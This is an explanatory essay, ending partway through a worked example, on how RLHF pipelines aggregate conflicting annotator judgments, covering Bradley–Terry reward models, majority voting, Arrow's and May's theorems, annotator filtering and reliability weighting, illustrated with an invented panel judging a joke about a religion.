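# The voting rules inside AI preference training: majority labels, averaging, adjudication and demographic reweighting

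## How human judgments become a reward signal

In preference training, people compare a language model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator (a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation) sees a prompt with two or more candidate responses and marks which one is better. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each response a single score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

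Annotators disagree, sometimes for reasons that more care would not remove. Two people can understand a joke about a religion equally well and still differ on whether an assistant should tell it. A reward model gives each response only one score, so some procedure has to turn the conflicting judgments into that score. Such a procedure is an aggregation rule, similar to the rules for counting votes in an election, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual description of reward modeling as statistical estimation hides the choice of rule. They instead use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions.

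### From prompt to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. The model is long out of date, but Halpern and colleagues still treat its sequence of training steps as the standard case.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise judgments, so ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. A reward model was trained on these pairs to predict which response an annotator would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered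 about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers in place of all the annotators, who labeled nothing at this stage, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring answers.

The link between judgments and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one response beats another:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

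Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two responses to it. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and P is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. The reward model gives response y the score r(x, y). The logistic function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1.1 gives about 0.75, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding five points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

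To find the scores, the developer minimizes a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the data. Each recorded comparison adds −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) to the total. This penalty shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Suppose the only data are four judgments on a single pair, three for y and one for y′. The total is lowest when y scores about 1.1 higher than y′, because the model then predicts that annotators will choose y 75 percent of the time, as they did in the data.

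In this simple case, the fitted gap between scores reflects the share of annotators on each side but not the reason they split, because the formula contains one r, with no index for the annotator. Four people who would each pick y three times out of four produce the same gap as three people who always pick y and one who never does. Under the usual reading, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared truth.

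The last step turns scores into behavior. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With no limit on what the model can represent, the solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting model, π the trained one, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Take two responses that the starting model finds equally likely, with the 1.1 gap from above. At β = 1 the trained model prefers the winner by three to one, just as the annotators did. At β = 3 the odds are 27 to one. A quarter of the annotators has become one response in 28, and nobody took a second vote. Halpern and colleagues warn about this effect in general terms: an aggregation error that looks minor in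 the reward model can grow large in the policy.

Some developers do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, but it relies on the same logistic form, so it still aggregates the human judgments.

### Where many judgments become one

Developers can merge conflicting judgments at four places in this pipeline: the label, the loss function, the contested item and the weighting of annotators.

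When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer can store every judgment or only the majority label, meaning the side with more votes. With only the majority label, a 51 to 49 split looks the same in the stored data as a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent deployments, developers discard the vote shares on purpose and treat them as noise.

Other developers avoid the question by asking only one person. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Where they had three labels, taking the most common one raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, an improvement if the researchers are the right standard. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT because of cost. When an item has only one annotator, whoever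 assigns the work determines whose view enters the data.

Single labels also make it hard to know how much annotators disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. That average could come from a panel that splits roughly 84 to 16 on every item, or from one that is unanimous on a little under half the items and evenly divided on the rest. The average does not distinguish between these situations, which are very different for a developer worried about conflicts of values.

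The loss function merges judgments later and less visibly. Developers usually train on pairwise comparisons pooled from many annotators, with no record of who made which. Minimizing the loss then determines how much a win on one pair counts against a defeat on another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. Under idealized conditions, the Bradley–Terry loss produces the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

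Developers often decide the outcome of contested items before counting any votes. They may send them to an adjudicator, a person or small group with the final say, or drop them. Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering out low-confidence labels and found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Written instructions can settle a dispute even earlier. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines for InstructGPT's annotators, answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and had selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the model therefore reflects the researchers' preferences as well. When criteria conflicted, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person following both sets of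 instructions could give opposite judgments on the same pair.

The Bradley–Terry loss implicitly weights annotators by how many comparisons they complete, because it adds up comparisons and has no term for people. An annotator who completes a thousand comparisons has ten times the influence of one who completes a hundred. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs, which stops a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Annotators who rank more prompts still have more influence. Ouyang and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. Survey researchers handle a related problem with post-stratification weights. Applied here, a group's weight would be its share of the target population divided by its share of the annotators.

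In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that who sets such weights should also be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice. They observe that a few decision-makers currently make most of the consequential design choices in AI development.

### Axioms and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory starts from a preference profile, the full record of each person's preferences among the options. An aggregation rule turns a profile into a single collective label, score, ranking or choice. Common rules can pick different winners from the same profile, so the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, from a Stanford course on machine learning from human preferences, treats the choice among them as a value judgment. Theorists compare rules by which general properties, or axioms, each one satisfies.

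A voting rule is anonymous if its result depends on the preferences and not on who holds them, so two annotators could exchange rankings without changing the result. Pooling comparisons can violate anonymity because it gives equal weight to each comparison rather than to each annotator. If one annotator did most of the work, exchanging views with a colleague would change the outcome. Some people deliberately give up anonymity in some cases to give an affected minority extra weight.

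Unanimity is more modest. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective order of two options depend only on how each person orders those two. If some annotators change their minds about a third response but each annotator's ranking of the first two stays the same, the collective order of those two must stay the same.

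Majority voting on one pair at a time satisfies all of these, but it can fail to produce a coherent group ranking. Suppose three people rank three options as X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

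Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, showed in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions in the form now standard:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
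- Unanimity (in the literature, "weak Pareto"), as above.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as above.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow's theorem states that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions for a finite group and three or more options. An anonymous rule, which treats all annotators alike, has no dictator when there are two or more annotators, so it must violate at least one of the other four conditions.

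Critics most often question the independence condition. Suppose one annotator ranks X just above Y, while another ranks Y first and X last, with four responses in between. Under independence, these two judgments cancel out exactly, although the four responses in between could reasonably be taken as evidence that the second annotator cares more. The main argument for independence is that it guards against manipulation. If a rule uses the positions of other responses, a voter can help a favorite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last. This is a serious worry in elections, but Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, find it less pressing in reward learning, where there are very many options and the output is a scoring function rather than a winner.

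Arrow also limited his rules to the order of people's preferences, leaving out their strength, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A pairwise judgment likewise records which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much.

### Why the theorem is a warning and not a verdict

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that any rule for training an AI system democratically that respects unanimity, independence and transitivity must give all decision-making authority to a single annotator. This is correct for the kind of rule Arrow's theorem covers, but reward learning is only partly of that kind. Dai and Fleisig describe how it differs from an ordinary election.

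| | Election | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list of candidates | An unlimited space of prompts and responses, of which annotators see samples |
| Judges | A fixed set of voters | A sample of annotators, who may not represent the population |
| Input | Often a full ranking from every voter | Scattered comparisons, with few annotators per response |
| Output | One winner, or the top few | A score for any response, including unseen ones |
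| Test | Axioms, or the welfare lost by the choice | Performance on new prompts and responses |

Arrow's theorem applies to the left-hand column, where a voting rule receives everyone's complete ranking of a fixed set of options. A reward model never has complete rankings and has to generalize from a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization: to responses that nobody judged, to prompts outside the training set, and to people who were never annotators. Ouyang and colleagues tested a narrow form of the third. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and predicted the judgments of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators whose judgments were in the training data. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reward model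 would predict the wider public's judgments.

Training also produces a policy rather than a ranking. A policy is a distribution over responses, so it can give some probability to each side of a dispute. Arrow's theorem is still more relevant than this difference suggests, because the standard pipeline ranks responses by score before randomizing among them. In the formula above for the trained policy, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so the highest-scoring responses gain the most. Methods that work directly from the pairwise preferences can avoid the ranking.

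Suppose every annotator ranks all of a fixed set of responses to one prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score. Provided that the best-fitting scores are finite, reward learning then orders the responses as the Borda count does. The Borda count meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence of irrelevant alternatives. No annotator is a dictator, but annotators' views of a third response can affect the order of the other two. Whether that is acceptable has long been disputed, and Arrow's theorem does not settle it.

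Actual reward models can do worse than Arrow's theorem requires. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalizations of it fail basic axioms, including unanimity. The proof concerns linear reward models, which represent each response as a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them. The same weights have to serve every comparison, so if most comparisons pull them in one direction, the best overall fit can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator chose. No standard voting rule makes that mistake. It falls outside Arrow's theorem because it comes from the need to generalize, not from conflict between people.

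Dai and Fleisig noted in 2024 that RLHF research had concentrated almost entirely on generalization and neglected aggregation. They also caution against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is hopeless, since which axioms are worth having depends on the decision. That seems to me the right way to use the theorem. A developer who claims to have merged conflicting rankings neutrally has given up at least one axiom, and it is fair to ask which.

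### An invented panel of ten annotators

The following example is invented, and its groups don't represent any real population. Every annotator ranks every response, so the data is much more complete than real training data.

A user asks an assistant for a joke about a religion. Response A tells the joke in full, response B tells a gentler one, and response C politely declines. Six of ten annotators rank A over B over C because they want the full joke but would take a gentler one over a refusal. The other four rank B over C over A because they like the gentler joke best but would rather the assistant decline than tell the full version.

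Eight annotators belong to group M and two to group N. The people who will use the assistant, the target population, are half M and half N.

| Group | A over B over C | B over C over A | Annotators | Share of panel | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 6 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| N | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Each ranking contains three pairwise judgments (A against B, A against C, B against C), so the panel supplies 30. The table shows the order of each annotator's preferences but not their strength, so an annotator who ranks A last may find it slightly tasteless or deeply insulting.

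Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle, cannot arise on this panel. The responses lie along a line from the full joke to the refusal, and each annotator has a favorite point on it and likes responses less the further they are from that point. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles. If two aggregation rules disagree about these ten people, it is because the rules count different things.

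## When disagreement is error, ambiguity or a conflict of values

All ten annotators in the invented panel read the responses and meant what they marked. With real data, a developer sees that six people chose one response and four chose another, but not why. The four may have misread something, understood the task differently, or wanted something else from an assistant. Only the last is a dispute that the developer needs an aggregation rule to settle.

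### Correct it, rewrite it, or choose a rule

An error is a judgment that the annotator would withdraw after a careful second look. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found one in a dataset about whether a source text supports a given sentence. The text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled "inconsistent". The remedy is to correct the label, which does not override any annotator's considered view.

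When an item is ambiguous, careful people interpret it differently and so answer different questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Which is better depends on what the user meant. The instructions given to annotators can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

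Counting votes on an ambiguous item mixes answers to different questions, so the developer should rewrite the item or the instruction and ask again. Sometimes annotators lack information about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes a human study in which annotators' beliefs about a system's capabilities affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs.

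The disagreement over the joke about a religion is a conflict of values, in a broad sense that includes taste, so the developer has to choose a rule for settling it. Instructing annotators to prefer refusals whenever a joke concerns religion would also end the disagreement, but it would do so by deciding the dispute for them rather than by clarifying the question.

A careless judgment can match a sincere one. Suppose an eleventh annotator joins the panel and always picks the left-hand response without reading. When the refusal is on the left and the full joke on the right, his choice matches the sincere choice of four others, and the vote becomes 6 to 5. The developer should drop his judgment because it is worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to discount the other four. A developer who treated dissent as a sign of carelessness would flag all five, and would miss him on any item where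 the popular response was on the left.

### How to tell them apart

The most direct check for carelessness is to show annotators an item they have already judged, without reminding them of their answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose monitoring annotators by their self-consistency, and they model a careless answer as a coin flip. Suppose an annotator has a settled view of a pair and answers carefully with probability q. Two careful answers always match. If either answer is a coin flip, they match half the time. The chance of a match is therefore

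q² + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + q²)/2

On a repeated item, an annotator who always guesses matches their earlier answer 50 percent of the time, and one who answers carefully four times out of five and otherwise guesses matches it 82 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person. With 20 repeats, an 82 percent match rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That many repeats is enough to identify someone who always guesses, but not to rank two fairly careful annotators.

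Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient. They assigned these categories using their own reading of each item. They also examined only cases where the scores conflicted, so the counts don't show how common either problem is.

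Scoring the same answer differently the second time doesn't prove that an annotator was careless. One annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person could reasonably find that answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Consistent scores don't prove that the annotator understood the task either, since a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will probably do so both times.

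A variant of this test changes the wording but not the request. For the dataset *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Such gaps show sensitivity to wording only if the paired prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher judged that they were.

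Attention checks are items with an obvious answer, such as a response that just repeats the prompt. An annotator in PRISM once scored such a response at 91, which suggests that they hadn't read it. An annotator who passes a check has paid attention to an easy item, but may still be careless on difficult ones or have no opinion about them. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass, but they give no figures for this. Developers can also compare annotators with an expert, but Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because an annotator may legitimately differ from the expert.

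Asking for reasons is most useful for finding ambiguity. If one annotator writes that the database user wanted role-play and another that the user wanted an explanation, the developer knows what to clarify. Reasons are weaker evidence of why someone made a choice. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants compared unfamiliar texts and the experimenter secretly swapped their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. People who don't notice that a choice isn't theirs may also explain it fluently, so a plausible reason doesn't prove the preference was real. This is also why asking annotators to confirm an answer they can see is a much weaker check than having them answer again without seeing it.

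The remaining test is whether a person's judgments are consistent across items. Someone who objects on principle to jokes about religion should mark down other jokes of that kind. To check this, the developer needs annotator-level data, which keeps each person's judgments under a pseudonymous identifier, rather than pooled comparisons.

Li and colleagues had such data, along with their annotators' demographic and psychological traits. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to rate them as less harmful. Traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the researchers allowed traits to interact. These percentages understate how systematic the disagreement is, because the total variance includes the large differences between mild and dangerous prompts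 that nearly everyone recognizes. Two people of the same age, education and politics can also hold different but steady views. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their ratings, which would be hard to explain if the differences between people were random.

A stable pattern can still have a cause other than values, such as an annotator misunderstanding an instruction in the same way every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained stress could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, so that combining the judgments would not cancel the effect. They do not measure this effect.

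### What people disagree about in preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual annotators' judgments in two datasets of paired responses to mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The public versions had contained only merged labels, and HelpSteer2's publishers had left out items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had reported ties or only slight preferences. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

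The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
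| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Which kind of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes by the language model that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

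The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. Three of the paper's authors assigned the causes, rather than the annotators who had disagreed. Their agreement on the full set of causes for a pair was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They knew that each pair was contested, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. Finding a difference that people could sincerely care about doesn't show that it decided their choice. Coding the pairs on which annotators agreed would show how often the same differences occur without causing a dispute. Even if the assigned causes are correct, the table contains more disputes about style than about morality, and a clearer request from the user might settle some of them.

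Standard reward models don't identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models and tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses indicated strong disagreement among annotators. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the results ranged from 0.44 to 0.49. Training on every judgment instead of majority labels made no useful difference. Models that predict a distribution of judgments did better.

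### The case for treating dissent as noise

Much disagreement is probably error. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They had several language models relabel the examples, and two researchers rechecked each one where the models contradicted the original label. Between 6 and 21 percent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true rates may be higher, since this procedure misses mistakes that the models shared. Correcting the labels raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15 percent.

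Error alone, without any conflict of values, could explain why InstructGPT's annotators agreed only 73 percent of the time. If they all had the same view of every item and each independently gave the wrong answer 16 percent of the time, two annotators would agree about 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise therefore want to remove errors or limit their effect. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues regard flipped preferences as ubiquitous and propose a training method more robust to them. Liu and colleagues cite several papers reporting noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets. If errors are independent and each annotator is right more often than wrong, adding votes tends to cancel them out, as in the Condorcet jury theorem. A developer who keeps every dissenting judgment also keeps errors such as misclicks.

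The case for treating disagreement as error is strongest where there is a right answer, as in the study by Nahum and colleagues. Estimating noise in preferences requires a standard of correctness. If that standard is the majority's choice, every sincere dissent counts as an error, and the estimate can't show how much of the disagreement was sincere.

### Who a filter removes

The same problem arises when developers filter annotators by how often they agree with others. On the invented panel, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The six annotators who like the full joke agree with the majority on all three pairs. The other four agree with it only on B over C, which is one pair in three. A filter that requires 50 percent agreement removes those four, including both members of group N. Average agreement between pairs of annotators then rises from 64 to 100 percent, which would look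 like a great improvement on a quality report even though nobody on the panel had made a mistake.

Filtering can also affect the judgments people give. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It describes selection procedures that treat low disagreement as a sign that an annotator is suitable, and workers who put compliance with the client ahead of honest judgment to avoid losing money. If annotators expect to be penalized for disagreeing, some of their disagreement never reaches the dataset.

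Comparing annotators with their own earlier answers avoids this circularity, and all ten members of the panel would pass. But a consistency filter can still favor one side of a dispute. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score, which is the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance in random sets of their ratings. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the less consistent annotators are simply careless, their errors make the combined judgment more permissive instead of canceling out.

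Ghafouri and colleagues say in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller number. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the figure in the abstract may be the sum of two opposite filters. The abstract also describes the 13-point difference as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

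The inconsistency score is questionable because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates an innocent privacy question at 5 and a request to stalk someone at 95 has high variance within the theme. People who judge the particular request may therefore be scored as less consistent than those who react to its topic.

Demographic and psychological traits did little to predict which annotators were inconsistent, so filtering out the inconsistent ones would not obviously exclude one social group. It would, however, remove many of the more permissive annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. A developer who called the stricter labels more accurate would need a standard of harm that doesn't come from the remaining annotators.

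## Majority vote

Correcting errors and rewriting ambiguous items doesn't resolve disagreements between people who want different things, so these are usually settled by counting votes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Dataset creators who merged several annotators' labels mostly used majority vote, and the creators of only three datasets reported using a statistical model instead. The survey covers published datasets, so it provides little evidence about the private data that AI companies train on.

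A majority label records which response got more votes, but not how many. With an even number of annotators, the developer needs a rule for ties, such as flipping a coin or asking one more person.

On the invented panel, A beats B by 6 to 4, A beats C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 10 to 0. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Majority voting reduces the panel's 30 judgments to three labels, which don't show that one vote was unanimous and the other two were close. The same four people made all eight judgments on the losing side. These included four of group N's six judgments and four of group M's 24.

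### The argument from fairness

Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every set of votes produces a result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: as before, it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so neither option has a built-in advantage.
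- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie and one voter moves toward an option, that option wins. If an option is already winning, extra support can't make it lose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives May's result as an early example of a characterization theorem, which shows that exactly one rule satisfies a given set of conditions.

The proof can be worked through with the panel's ten annotators. Suppose five prefer A, five prefer B, and the rule picks A. If all ten switch sides, neutrality requires B to win. But the count is still five to five, so anonymity requires A to win again. The rule must therefore declare a tie at five to five. If one supporter of B then switches to A, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in A's favor, so A must win the panel's actual vote of 6 to 4.

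A developer might reasonably reject some of these conditions for the joke. Neutrality sets the same vote threshold for the full joke and the gentler one. Someone who thinks needless offense is worse than needless caution could require seven votes out of ten before the assistant tells the full joke, and B would then win. Anonymity gives every panelist's vote equal weight, so group N has a fifth of the votes although it makes up half of the users. May's voters also report only which option they prefer, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

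The theorem also covers only two options, and the panel has three. It justifies each of the three labels separately, but not the ranking that a reward model builds from them. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) shows that when each voter names a single favorite among many options, plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, is the only rule that satisfies May's conditions. That would apply to an interface that asks annotators to pick the best of several responses, and here A would win with six votes to B's four. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies a longer list of axioms, including independence of irrelevant alternatives and resistance to strategic voting, on any set of possible preferences where some rule can satisfy them all. Single-peaked preferences, like those of the joke panel, are the classic example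 of such a set. The fairness argument for A is therefore reasonably strong, provided that these ten people are the right electorate and that the strength of their preferences doesn't matter.

### The argument from accuracy

Condorcet defended majority voting in 1785 as a way to find the truth. His jury theorem has three premises. One of two options is correct, each voter picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent of one another. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

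P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The chance rises with n and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, it falls toward zero instead.

The previous section showed that annotators who are each right 84 percent of the time would produce the agreement rate that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among three of them would be right 93 percent of the time, and a vote among five 97 percent.

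The independence premise fails most often. Suppose a badly worded guideline misleads annotators on a tenth of the items, so that each annotator is right 30 percent of the time on those items and 90 percent of the time on the rest. A single annotator is then right on 84 percent of items overall. Adding annotators raises accuracy to at most about 91 percent, with a panel of seven. Accuracy then falls back toward 90 percent as the panel grows, because a large panel gets nearly all the misleading items wrong.

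The summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI show the same pattern. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If labelers had made independent errors at a uniform rate, agreement would have risen to 81 percent. Shared errors or mistakes in the researchers' own labels could explain the shortfall.

For the joke, the problem is the premise that one option is correct. If nothing makes one response correct apart from what people want, then p has no meaning and the theorem doesn't apply. A developer could define the correct response as the one that most of the population prefers. Then p is the majority's share of the population, and the theorem shows that large polls identify the more popular option more reliably than small ones. This gives no reason to think that the more popular option is better.

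The theorem applies more naturally if the developer has a written policy, for instance that the assistant may joke about beliefs but not insult believers. Annotators can then be right or wrong about whether a particular joke breaks that policy. Their votes are evidence about how the policy applies, but not about whether it is a good policy.

### How extra annotators erase a minority

The jury theorem's arithmetic is the same when people disagree about values, but it then measures something less welcome, the probability that the larger group outvotes the smaller one. Suppose a large population splits 60 to 40 on a certain kind of joke, and for each item the developer draws annotators independently and keeps the majority label. The smaller group's view becomes the label only when its members outnumber the others on that panel by chance.

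| Annotators per item | Share of items the 40 percent side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

A developer who assigns more annotators to each item to improve quality therefore removes more of the minority's view from the data. Collecting a single judgment per item keeps the minority's share at 40 percent across the dataset, although it records only one side of each item.

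The difference carries over to the trained model. Suppose the reward model distinguishes these jokes only by type, and the starting model is equally likely to produce either type. With the same population and β = 1 in the formula for the trained policy, the trained model would produce the more popular type 60 percent of the time after training on single judgments, 68 percent after majorities of five, and 98 percent after majorities of 101.

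The developer can have accurate labels without losing the minority's views by keeping the vote count. With 101 annotators, the vote split on an item has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with 22 points for five annotators. The larger panel gives a much better measurement of how divided people are, but keeping only the majority label discards that measurement.

### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

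Simple majority voting gives careless annotators the same vote as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for dealing with this when nobody knows the correct answers. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which is hidden, and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. It estimates both together. In a simplified version, where each annotator k has a single accuracy pₖ, the procedure is as follows:

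1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional truth.
3. Recompute the labels, giving annotator k's vote the weight ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

An annotator who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of about 2.9, and one who is right 50 percent of the time gets zero. This works well against the annotator in the previous section who always picked the left-hand response. If the developer shuffles the positions, that annotator is right about half the time, so his weight soon falls to about zero.

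It works badly when some annotators consistently disagree with the majority. Suppose the ten annotators judge several hundred pairs of jokes. On a third of the pairs, everyone has the same preference, as with B and C. On the rest, they split into the same groups of six and four as they did on A and B. Each annotator also marks the wrong response by accident 5 percent of the time. All ten are equally careful, and each would give the same answer to a repeated pair about 90 percent of the time.

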